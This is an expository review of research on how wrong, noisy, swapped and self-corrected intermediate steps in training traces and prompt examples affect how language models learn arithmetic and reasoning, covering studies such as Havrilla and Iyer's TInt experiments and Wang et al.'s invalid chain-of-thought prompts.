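# Effects of erroneous, noisy and self-correcting intermediate steps in training traces

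## Training traces and the ways their steps can be wrong

A training trace is a step-by-step solution from which a language model learns to solve similar problems. Many researchers call the steps between the problem and the final answer a chain of thought, and some call them a scratchpad. Developers usually want correct steps and filter out traces that look bad, but some researchers deliberately put errors into the traces and then test what the model has learned. The errors include false digits, invalid logic, steps from another problem, and mistakes followed by corrections. If a model learns as well from traces with wrong arithmetic as from correct ones, it did not need the correct arithmetic.

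Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) provided early evidence that traces help in *Show Your Work*. They trained models on 100,000 additions of up to eight digits. On additions of nine and ten digits, models that gave the sum directly failed completely, while models that first wrote out the carries improved steadily as model size increased. But with only 374 Python tasks for training, a model that traced each program line by line predicted 5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 10% for a model that answered directly.

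### How a model learns from a trace

Take the sum 47 + 38 = 85. A clean trace, meaning one in which every step is correct and belongs to the problem, could run like this:

7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Answer: 85.

A language model handles this text as a string of tokens, which are words, digits or fragments of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which does come next gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

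loss = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the whole text, and mₜ is a switch that is either 0 or 1. If the model gives the 5 in "15" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.11 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The formula counts a carry digit as much as a digit of the answer and doesn't distinguish true steps from false ones. If every digit, arithmetic sign, word and punctuation mark is one token, the clean trace and its answer come to 26 tokens. Only two of these are digits of the answer, so the model trains mostly on the steps.

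Fine-tuning usually excludes the problem from the loss and includes every token after it. Label masking excludes further tokens, typically the mistakes. The model still reads a masked token and bases later predictions on it, but training no longer pushes the model to produce it. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, keeping wrong first answers in the text as context and computing the loss only on the critique and the revision.

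Developers can use traces in prompting, fine-tuning or pretraining. In prompting, they put a few solved sums before the new one. The examples steer the model without changing its weights, so it must already have most of the skill. Supervised fine-tuning applies the loss above to an existing model, over thousands of traces. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the traces shape the model from the beginning. On polynomial evaluation, Nye and colleagues found that traces raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% with prompting and from 31.8% to 50.7% with fine-tuning, but these results are not directly comparable because the prompted model was about seventeen times larger. The stage also seems to matter when traces contain errors. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) found that prompted models were more sensitive to wrong digits than fine-tuned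 ones.

### One sum, written five ways

| Kind of trace | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 85 |
| Local error | 7 + 8 = 13, write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 85 |
| Propagating error | 7 + 8 = 13, write 3, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 83 |
| Swapped | 2 + 9 = 11, write 1, carry 1. 6 + 1 + 1 = 8. | 85 |
| Retry | 7 + 8 = 14, go back, 7 + 8 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. | 85 |

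The local and the propagating error both start with 13 written for 15, but only the propagating error affects later steps. Havrilla and Iyer call the two static and dynamic noise. They add static noise after a program has finished the trace, by flipping digits or deleting lines, and dynamic noise while the program is still computing, by corrupting a number that later steps then use. They suspect that a model can use the correct parts of a trace to overcome a local error. The 5 in "write 5" still follows from the 7 and the 8 in the problem, even though the step in between is wrong. A propagating error leaves the model less correct information to use, because the later steps and the answer agree with the mistake.

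The trace that ends in 83 would be a wrong-answer trace if a model had written it as its own attempt. Its tens column is still correct, which is one reason to hesitate before discarding such attempts.

The swapped trace contains the steps for 62 + 19. Each step is true, but none concerns 47 + 38 (the 8 in the tens column matches by coincidence). The term "retry data" comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), where a special marker after each mistake signals backtracking. In the paper's school-style word problems, a faulty step names a quantity that the solver cannot work out yet. The marker appears before any arithmetic is done, so these mistakes are not miscalculations.

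### Two opposed expectations

Training on "7 + 8 = 14" raises the probability that the model will write 14, and Ye and colleagues name this as the main danger of their own method. The harm depends on how often the mistake occurs. If "7 + 8 =" continues with 15 in 80% of the training traces and with 14 in the rest, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those shares. A model that always writes its most probable token will then write 15 every time, while one that samples from its probabilities will write 14 one time in five. Ye and colleagues argue similarly that the correct step remains the most probable at an error rate of 0.2. It can remain so even at 0.5 if the mistakes are spread over many different wrong options, but not if they always put the same wrong digit in the same place.

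The contrary expectation comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game from a human's laps. Adding more laps did not help. The laps were so alike that they showed the program little about how to recover from its own mistakes, and it kept falling off the track. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so the program got stuck when it stood right against one. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each of T steps while it remains in situations the expert has visited, and at every step once it has left them. One early mistake can then spoil all the remaining steps, and the expected number of mistakes can grow with T²ε instead of Tε. For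 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, the upper bound is one mistake per run instead of one per hundred runs. Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner drive, collects the expert's choice for each situation the learner reaches, adds these choices to the training data and trains again. After fifteen rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

A model that learns only from clean traces is in much the same position as that kart. It has seen "7 + 8 = 15" many times but never "7 + 8 = 14". During training, it also always continues from the given text, even where its own guess would have been different. If it writes 14 in use, no training example shows whether it should next write a 4, write a 5 or take back the 14. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias, and *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) attributes the remedy of showing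 a learner its own outputs to Ross and colleagues. Retry data fill the gap by showing a mistake followed by its correction. This works even under label masking, because the model still sees the mistake before the correct step.

The harm from this mismatch is less settled than the T² figure suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall need only grow linearly with the number of steps. The result holds for the logarithmic loss, which next-token training uses, and assumes that one set of weights serves every step and that the learner can in principle copy the expert exactly. Training this way limits the shortfall by making departures from the expert's path rare, but it does not help a model that has already departed.

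*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. The researchers had models keep a running total over many turns and rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited error did not count against it. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. This fits the mismatch argument, but it also looks like imitation, with the model adding more errors to a record that already contains them. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before replying did not show the effect. However, their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, so they may have ignored the earlier errors rather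 than corrected them.

Some recent training methods build recovery into the data. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's failed attempts halfway, had the same model continue from there several times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They masked the failed half and trained on the rest. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 30.0% to 37.5% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, compared with 34.7% after training on an equal number of ordinary correct traces. The advantage over ordinary traces can't be attributed to recovery alone. The method never checks that the failed half contains an error, and every recovery trace comes from a problem the model had got wrong at least once, so the problems themselves may be more instructive.

 

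When the expert asked about the learner's mistakes is another language model, its guidance can be unreliable. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, found that a teacher model's predictions drift further from their usual pattern the longer it reads a student's flawed trace, so its guidance gets worse where the student most needs it.

Evidence is mixed on whether mistakes need to be masked. Ye and colleagues found masking unnecessary when they pretrained on retry data. *SWE-Lego* (2026), which fine-tunes models to repair software, kept failed commands in the context but masked them. Removing the mask lowered the smaller model's score by 2.0 percentage points and the larger model's by 2.2. One plausible reason for the difference is that Ye and colleagues chose their mistakes at random, whereas a software agent tends to repeat the same malformed command, and a repeated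 mistake is easier to learn.

### Right answers and valid traces

A model can write a false step and still give the right answer, 85, as in the table's local error. It could also write every step correctly and then give 58. Researchers therefore need two scores. Answer accuracy is the share of problems with the right final answer. Trace validity is whether every step passes a mechanical check against the problem. The swapped trace is correct arithmetic but fails this check because its digits are not the problem's. The retry trace passes only if the checker accepts retractions.

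Steps written in ordinary prose can rarely be checked this way, so the strictest work uses formal tasks. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps one list of cells to explore and another of cells it has finished with. Their checker replays each operation in a trace and rejects the trace if, for example, a step enters a wall or marks a cell as finished when it was not on the list to explore, or if the trace leads to a different path from the one in the answer. Even models trained only on correct traces produced correct answers with invalid traces. One such model solved 16.2% of the longest test problems, which were longer than any in training, and only 51.8% of those solutions came with a valid trace.

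The second figure doesn't show how closely the model followed the procedure, because one wrong operation makes a whole trace invalid. A trace of 4,000 tokens contains about 800 operations, and if each were right with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others, only about 45% of traces would be valid. An invalid trace is not a sound derivation, but the model may still have followed the procedure in almost every step. A valid trace also doesn't prove that the model's answer came from it.

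### What a trace might supply

A clean trace could help a model in four ways. It contains facts, such as 7 + 8 = 15. It demonstrates a procedure, such as adding digits from right to left and carrying. It has a form, meaning the order and layout of the steps and where the answer appears. It also gives the model extra computation before the answer.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so all the work must fit into those layers if the model has to answer immediately. Each further token adds another pass, and later positions can use what earlier ones computed. Written steps also store intermediate results in the text, as Nye and colleagues pointed out, but the extra passes can help even when the text has no content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested a small model on deciding whether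 any three items in a list sum to zero. The model failed when it had to answer immediately, but reached 100% accuracy with a row of dots in place of the steps. It learned to use the dots only after training that also included written steps of a kind it could compute in parallel. Dots cannot replace written steps in problems where each result depends on the one before.

Much larger models now benefit from filler text without any such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. On a simpler task, filler made of counting sequences or alphabets worked about as well as dots, but scrambled versions did roughly ten points worse, so the form of the filler appears to matter even when it has no content.

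Different kinds of damage affect different properties of a trace. A local error makes a fact false without changing the trace's form or length. After a propagating error, the trace still follows the procedure but leads to a wrong answer. Retry data demonstrate how to recover from an error, but they also make the trace longer, so an experiment has to rule out the additional computation as the cause of any gain. A swapped trace has true facts, a sound procedure, and the usual form and length, but is unrelated to the problem it is paired with. If a model still gains from swapped traces, the gain cannot come from steps that solve the given problem.

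## Prompt examples with invalid reasoning

Early evidence that wrong steps can work almost as well as right ones came from prompting. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the reasoning in every solved problem in two standard prompts so that it no longer supported the answer. Models given these prompts still did far better than models given only questions and answers.

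### Invalid steps in word problems

In one of the solved problems, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left. The original solution calculates 32 + 42 = 74 and then 74 − 35 = 39. The rewritten solution starts with the sister having 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, continues with 10 + 35 = 45 and ends with 45 − 6 = 39. Each calculation is correct, but the 6 has no source in the problem or the earlier steps, and the procedure doesn't answer the question.

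Wang and colleagues split a solution into two components. Bridging objects are the numbers, equations or names needed to reach the answer, such as the 74. Language templates are the words around them, such as "in total they had". Each component can be relevant, meaning it concerns the things in the question, and coherent, meaning no step depends on a later one. The invalid solution above is still relevant and coherent, because it uses the numbers from the question and builds each step on earlier ones.

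To see which properties matter, the researchers went back to the valid solutions and damaged one property at a time. In one version, they replaced 32, 42 and 35 with 19, 31 and 29 and recalculated the rest. In another, they kept the numbers but moved them into a story about the length of Patricia's hair. They also shuffled the numbers or the phrases to destroy the order. They tested four models on 800 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

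| Solved problems in the prompt | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Irrelevant numbers | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Wording out of order | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
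| Irrelevant wording | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that invalid steps preserve more than 80 to 90% of the performance of valid ones. That figure includes the problems a model can solve without any steps. With text-davinci-002 (an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters), invalid steps preserved 73% of the gain that valid steps gave over answers alone on GSM8K. They preserved 76% of the gain on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that each need more than one fact.

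The remaining loss on GSM8K is also too large to be due to chance. The valid and invalid prompts led to different outcomes on 196 of the 800 problems, and the valid prompt did better on 134 of them. Two equally good prompts would have split the 196 roughly in half. The researchers nevertheless emphasise the other 62, where the invalid prompt did better, as a sign that validity has little to do with success.

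When text-davinci-002 reached a right answer after reading invalid solutions, its own steps were sound in almost every case. It was more easily misled by irrelevant solutions. When neither the numbers nor the wording of the example solutions came from the example's question, 15 of the 20 model solutions that the researchers read were about something other than the question asked, and accuracy fell below that of the answers-only prompt. The model may have copied irrelevance more readily because the mismatch between question and solution is the same simple pattern in every example, while the errors in invalid solutions differ from one example to the next.

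### Harder tasks

Critics objected that these results came from a handful of fairly easy tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova et al., 2023) therefore repeated the comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. Each prompt contained three examples with valid reasoning, invalid reasoning or answers alone. Each task had about 200 to 250 questions.

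In one example, the task is to evaluate "not ((not not True))", which is False. The invalid solution reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives. It then deletes another "not" for the same reason, and the two errors cancel out. All the invalid examples reach the right answer in a similar way.

Averaged over the tasks, prompts with valid reasoning scored highest, those with invalid reasoning scored slightly lower, and those with only answers scored lowest. The ranking varied considerably between tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues tested only Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on program code, and wrote each invalid example once without tuning it.

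The paper's description of the invalid reasoning as completely illogical is an overstatement. The Boolean example still begins with the correct rules for brackets and the order of operations, and it ends with a correct use of "not", so a model could learn much of the procedure from it.

While preparing the prompts, the researchers also found errors in the supposedly valid originals for at least three tasks. One solution replaced −41 with −61 halfway through and then gave −61 × −3 as 123. The product is 183, but 123 was the right answer to the original problem. The people who wrote the originals confirmed the errors. Published results for chain-of-thought prompting had therefore included some invalid reasoning that no one had noticed.

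### Do the examples only set a format?

Wang and colleagues think they got these results because the model had already learned to reason about such problems in pretraining. In their view, the examples mainly specified the form of the output, which was a series of steps in order and relevant to the question.

The last column of the table supports this. Google had trained Flan-PaLM on step-by-step solutions to arithmetic and factual questions, and no kind of damage noticeably changed its GSM8K score. Invalid steps also lowered the newer text-davinci-003's score by only 3 points, compared with 9 for its predecessor. But prior skill does not protect a model from every kind of error. Havrilla and Iyer found that GPT-4 was sensitive to noisy digits in arithmetic examples.

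The answers-only prompt is a poor baseline for judging what the steps contribute, because it leads the model to answer immediately, without the extra computation that written steps allow. A better comparison is a prompt that asks for steps but contains no examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) made this comparison with worked examples from the wrong subject. Examples from multiple-choice common-sense questions helped considerably on multiple-choice algebra questions, but much less on arithmetic problems that required a number. A plain instruction to reason step by step did better in both cases.

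Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that even correct examples no longer helped stronger models. All their prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer in a box. Common scoring programs ignored the box and took the last number in the text, so they marked some right answers wrong. Examples seemed to raise accuracy because they led the model to end with the answer. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, the prompt without examples did as well as prompts with examples, or better, in most comparisons on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

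Cheng and colleagues then damaged the examples far more than Wang and colleagues had, by shuffling all the words or replacing every word with "XXX". In most settings, this did not significantly lower the accuracy of three Qwen2.5 models. Older or smaller models, such as LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3.2-1B, still benefited from intact examples after the correction. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models lacked reasoning patterns that newer ones had learned in training.

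The format explanation therefore holds best for models that can already do the task. This limits what prompting can reveal about training. A model that can already subtract can get the right answer even when the example solution subtracts the wrong quantities, but a model that starts from random weights has no other procedure to use.

### Mistakes marked as mistakes

In the experiments described so far, nothing in the prompt marked the invalid reasoning as wrong. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, put wrong solutions next to correct ones and labelled them. In one problem, James writes a 3-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the correct solution arrives at 624 pages a year. The solution labelled as wrong contains the same calculations in a different order, so that James writes 624 pages a week and 12 a year. A program can produce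 such wrong solutions by shuffling the numbers or names in a correct one.

With four examples of this kind, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 69.2% to 79.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 56.8% on Bamboogle. In a preliminary test, the researchers also tried the kinds of damage Wang and colleagues defined. All of them helped when labelled, and invalid reasoning helped least (76.0% on GSM8K).

Part of the gain from contrastive examples could have come from repairing a poor baseline prompt. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, ordinary worked examples scored 67.2%, below the 69.3% for answers alone, which suggests that the baseline prompt was weak. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024) reported 81.0% on GSM8K for GPT-3.5-Turbo with ordinary examples, more than Chia and colleagues obtained with contrastive ones, though the two teams used different prompts and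 may have used different versions of the model.

Cui and colleagues added an explanation of the error to their examples, between the wrong solution and the correct one. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they also tested the examples without the explanation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Correct solutions only | Wrong solution added | Wrong solution and explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 68.00 | 70.80 | 72.00 |
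| Tracking swapped objects | 56.53 | 57.60 | 61.20 |
| Date calculations | 82.27 | 82.00 | 85.07 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 81.34 | 80.82 | 82.19 |
| GSM8K | 81.03 | 82.87 | 83.38 |

Leaving out the explanation reduced the gain on every task and turned it into a slight loss on two. Cui and colleagues infer that an unexplained mistake can confuse the model. The evidence of harm is weak, since the drop on date calculations is less than one question in 250. The choice of example problems can affect accuracy more than the errors do. On the penguin task, using different example problems raised DeepSeek 67B's accuracy with correct solutions alone from 73.97% to 81.51%, a gain of 7.54 points. Adding explained errors to the original problems raised it by 6.17 points.

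*LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) found explanations unnecessary in a broader test, which compared three kinds of prompt on seven models and four sets of mathematics problems. Prompts with labelled wrong and correct solutions but no explanations beat prompts that included explanations in 88% of cases, and beat prompts with only correct solutions in 85%. Because wrong solutions make a prompt longer, the researchers also tried a correct-only prompt with fourteen examples instead of eight to equalise the length. The prompt with wrong solutions still did better in over 80% of cases.

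The win percentages overstate the effect because they include tasks such as marking a given answer as right or wrong. On solving new problems, the average advantage was 1.6 points over correct solutions alone and 1.9 points over the version with explanations. The conflict with Cui and colleagues is also limited. Alazraki and colleagues tested only mathematics, and on GSM8K, which both teams used, leaving out the explanation had lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by only half a point. Explanations may matter more for tasks like tracking objects, where the label alone doesn't show where the error is.

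### A theory of noisy examples

Cui and colleagues had arrived at their method through a mathematical model of prompting. Each example in it consists of an input x, an intermediate result z and an answer y:

z = β·x,  y = z + ε

Here x is a list of d random numbers, β is a hidden list of weights, and ε is random noise. Every prompt has a new β, so a transformer can only infer it from the D examples in front of it. The transformer has a single layer with a simplified form of attention. It first estimates z for the new input, puts this estimate ẑ into the prompt, and then predicts the answer:

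ŷ = (1/D) Σᵢ yᵢ (a xᵢ·x + b zᵢ ẑ)

Training sets the weights a and b. Because the formula includes the original input x as well as ẑ, the model can partly compensate for an error in its intermediate result. A model that uses only the previous step cannot, and Cui and colleagues prove that its lowest achievable loss is higher.

Suppose the examples now contain random errors. An error in an answer yᵢ enters the prediction once and largely averages out over many examples. An error in an intermediate result zᵢ enters twice, because the model uses the zᵢ both to estimate ẑ and to weight the answers. In simulations, noisy answers hardly changed the loss, while noise in the inputs or intermediate results raised it significantly. According to the formal theorem, the loss added by noisy answers shrinks faster than 1/D, which seems too strong because the average of D independent errors normally has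 a variance proportional to 1/D.

This result need not contradict the finding that language models tolerate invalid steps, because the models differ in what they already know. In the theory, the model can learn about β only from the examples, so damaged steps remove information it needs. A language model solving a problem about chocolates already knows how to add without the prompt's examples. The theory implies that intermediate steps deserve care, but it does not show that labelled mistakes should help. Cui and colleagues present the use of wrong solutions as a conjecture, which they then tested.

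### Correct examples that hurt

Even correct solutions in the prompt can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000. On the AIME 2025 contest, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8%. Some of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their drop in accuracy.

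One of the two causes the researchers identify is that a model mistakes a similar-looking problem for the same problem and copies steps from it. In their illustration, the model had to arrange the digits 1 to 8 to make a number divisible by 22, and it copied from the example the idea of two groups that each sum to 18. This is not a good illustration, because the idea is correct for this problem. The two sets of alternate digits in such a number must each sum to 18.

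The other cause is that the model fails to transfer the method. In one case, the example listed pairs of neighbours that its problem ruled out. The new problem ruled out three occupied chairs in a row, but the model assumed that no two neighbouring chairs could be occupied.

If copying is part of the problem, removing the example before the final answer should help. Wang, Liang and colleagues let a model write its reasoning with the example in view, then deleted the example and asked for the answer. This recovered part of the loss. Their full method, Insight-to-Solve, has the model compare the two problems, note which techniques carry over, and write a new solution without seeing the old one. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.0% on AIME, up from 42.0% without examples. Adding rounds of self-correction raised the score to 51.3%. Taking the most common answer from 32 independent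 attempts without examples did slightly better, at 52.0%.

These results limit the claim by Cheng and colleagues that strong models mostly ignore examples. Their Qwen2.5 models were given short solutions or a few long ones, and performed almost as well when noise replaced the words. The reasoning models were given long solutions to closely related problems and used material from them. The difference may be due to the similarity of the problems or the length of the examples, since three reasoning traces can add thousands of tokens to a prompt. In either case, an example with correct steps is not necessarily useful.

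### The answer line as a confound

To find out which steps matter, many researchers instead corrupt some steps in a worked solution, give it to a model along with that same question, and check whether the model still gives the right answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that such tests can show where the answer is stated rather than where the reasoning takes place. Solutions in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 39".

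When Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy. After Garcia removed the answer line and left the reasoning in place, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%, which suggests that most of the original drop came from corrupting the answer line. In another set of problems, whose solutions did not restate the answer at the end, the first third mattered most.

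A second experiment varied the steps (correct or corrupted) and the final answer line (right or wrong) independently, using 300 problems for each combination. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B.

| Steps | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the steps lowered accuracy by 5 points when the answer line was right, whereas a wrong answer line lowered it by 60 points even when the steps were correct. The steps did contain usable information, because in a related test the model solved 58% of problems from solutions without an answer line, compared with 6% from the question alone. But when there was an explicit answer, the model relied on that instead. Larger models followed a wrong answer line less often. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it every time, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters in 30% of cases, and Qwen 2.5-32B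 in 1%. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen3-14B followed it in 48%.

For Qwen 2.5-7B, replacing the line with a neutral sentence lowered accuracy from about 61% to 27% before any step was corrupted, which makes the later comparison hard to interpret. Garcia recommends checking how often the model succeeds without the solution, recording where the solution states the answer, and corrupting each part of the solution in turn.

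The confound does not carry over directly to the prompts with invalid reasoning, because the answer to Leah's problem does not help a model solve a new one. The answers-only prompt also contained right answers, and text-davinci-002 scored only 15.4% with it. In some of the comparisons by Wang, Min and colleagues, however, the answers changed along with the steps. Seven of the eight arithmetic examples kept the right answer when the steps were invalid, but the answers changed when the numbers were irrelevant. Leah's problem, for example, ended in 21 instead of 39. Wrong answers in the examples may therefore explain part of the apparent importance of relevant numbers. Comparisons of local and propagating errors in training traces are hard to interpret for the same reason.

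## Arithmetic traces with local and propagating errors

Havrilla and Iyer fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic traces in which they controlled the kind and amount of error. Local errors did little harm to the model's addition until they replaced most of the digits. Errors that carried over into later steps began to do harm at lower error rates.

### From a program's run to a trace

Their framework, TInt (short for "traced int"), replaces a program's ordinary integers with objects that behave like non-negative integers and also record every operation on them. The researchers draw random inputs, run a function such as school addition, and print the record. They then remove the lines of code, which leaves a list of variables and their new values, and put spaces between digits so that the model reads each digit as a separate token. For 5 + 6, the trace shows the result and the carry set to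 0, the digits 5 and 6, their sum of 11, a 1 stored in the result and a 1 in the carry, and the final answer, 11.

The researchers can hide any part of the record. Multiplication calls the addition program repeatedly, and printing every addition step would make the traces too long for training. The trace for 24 × 8 therefore goes from 2 × 8 = 16 on one line to 19 on the next, without showing that the carried 3 was added. The model has to learn such hidden sums without written steps.

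Havrilla and Iyer fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million parameters, for ten passes over 20,000 traces and tested it on 1,000 new problems of the same kind. To find a median, the traced program sorts up to ten numbers and picks the middle one, or averages the middle two. The table gives accuracy without noise, in percent.

| Task | Answers only | Clean traces |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, up to 10 digits | 97.2 | 100 |
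| Subtraction, up to 10 digits | 97.9 | 100 |
| Multiplication, up to 5 digits | 39.6 | 90.7 |
| Division, up to 5 digits | 75.7 | 92.5 |
| Equal mixture of all four | 60.4 | 95.8 |
| Median | 30.6 | 97.0 |

The researchers then varied the share of traces that contained noise and the amount of noise in each. For local errors, they set the chance of changing each digit or deleting each line. For propagating errors, they set the chance of changing each newly created number. They never changed the numbers in the problem itself.

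### When most digits are wrong

Digit noise had no effect on addition as long as some traces remained clean. When every trace was noisy, the model still learned to add perfectly with 70% of the digits corrupted, but learned nothing at 90%. The threshold is uncertain because the paper puts the start of the collapse at 75% in one passage and 80% in another.

The model could learn from mostly corrupted digits because, even at a noise rate of 70%, the right digit is more common than any single wrong one. If the noise replaces a digit with a random one from 0 to 9, the right digit survives in 30% of cases and returns by chance in another 7%, so it appears 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. The paper's term, "flipping" a digit, could also mean that the new digit always differs from the old one, so the table gives the frequencies in percent for both readings.

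| Noise rate | Random redraw: right digit | Random redraw: each wrong digit | Forced change: right digit | Forced change: each wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 77.5 | 2.5 | 75 | 2.8 |
| 70 | 37 | 7 | 30 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 28 | 8 | 20 | 8.9 |
| 90 | 19 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 11.1 |

The training set is large enough for this difference to show. If the two numbers in each problem have independent random lengths of one to ten digits, 20,000 additions contain about 77,000 columns with two digits to add, so each of the 100 possible digit pairs occurs about 770 times. At 70% noise under random redraw, the correct digit follows a given pair about 285 times and each wrong digit about 54 times, so a model that always writes its most probable token will write the correct digit.

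If corruption always changes a digit to a different one, the digits stop carrying information at exactly 90%, which is where the model failed. If corruption redraws the digit at random, the right digit is still twice as common as any other at 90%, so the model failed even though it had something to learn from. On either reading, the digits would still carry information at 75% or 80%, so this calculation would not explain a collapse there.

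The calculation also doesn't explain the results without traces. When Havrilla and Iyer trained on answers alone, accuracy fell linearly to zero as the share of noisy examples rose, and the amount of noise in each example made little difference. Yet with half of the examples noisy, the right digit was still the most common one in every position. The model may have memorised the wrong answers. In the noise-free comparison, the answers-only models trained for 100 passes over the data instead of ten. If the noisy runs did the same, the model had plenty of time to memorise individual errors. With clean traces, the model needed only 1,000 examples to learn addition, so it could probably learn the rule before it memorised the noise. Havrilla and Iyer also give this efficiency as one reason why training with traces is robust to noise.

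Later work has found similar tolerance at lower noise rates. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports no significant loss of accuracy when Qwen3-4B was trained on traces with 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps corrupted. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to chain two facts about invented entities. It could still combine facts in new ways when a moderate share of the steps in its training traces was wrong. Both results are unsurprising if the right step remains by far the most common one.

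### Where the model finds clean information

The noise also corrupts the text from which the model predicts the next digit, a difficulty that counting digits leaves out. Before adding two digits, the trace copies them from the problem. At 70% noise, each copy is right only 37% of the time. Ignoring carries, the digit implied by the two copies comes next about 12% of the time, and each other digit just under 10%. Relying on the copies alone would therefore lower the loss by about 0.003 per digit compared with guessing. Reading the two digits from the problem would lower it by about 0.26, so training should strongly favour using the problem.

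Havrilla and Iyer propose that the model draws on several earlier steps and so depends less on any single one. They illustrate this with a diagram in which two correct steps in solving an equation outweigh a wrong third step, but they did not measure the model's attention or alter individual steps to see which ones affected its predictions. Their indirect evidence is that propagating errors, which leave few correct steps to use, do more damage than local errors. But a model that relied mostly on the uncorrupted problem would also tolerate local errors.

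*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) supports this alternative. The researchers trained a small model from random weights on three-digit addition, with traces that gave the digit sum and carry for each column. They then randomised the digit sums, the carries or both, but kept the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy. The researchers conclude that it could use correct steps but could also learn to add while ignoring wrong ones. Ignoring the steps is fairly easy in this task, since the same kind of model learned to add without any steps when it wrote the answer from right to left.

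*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* also tested how much such a right-to-left model relies on its earlier output. After training on correct sums, the model received an answer that began with two random wrong digits and had to predict the third. It gave the right digit in 81% of cases and was never off by more than one, so it took the digits to be added from the problem and used the earlier output at most for the carry. A model trained to write answers from left to right got the third digit right only 50% of the time.

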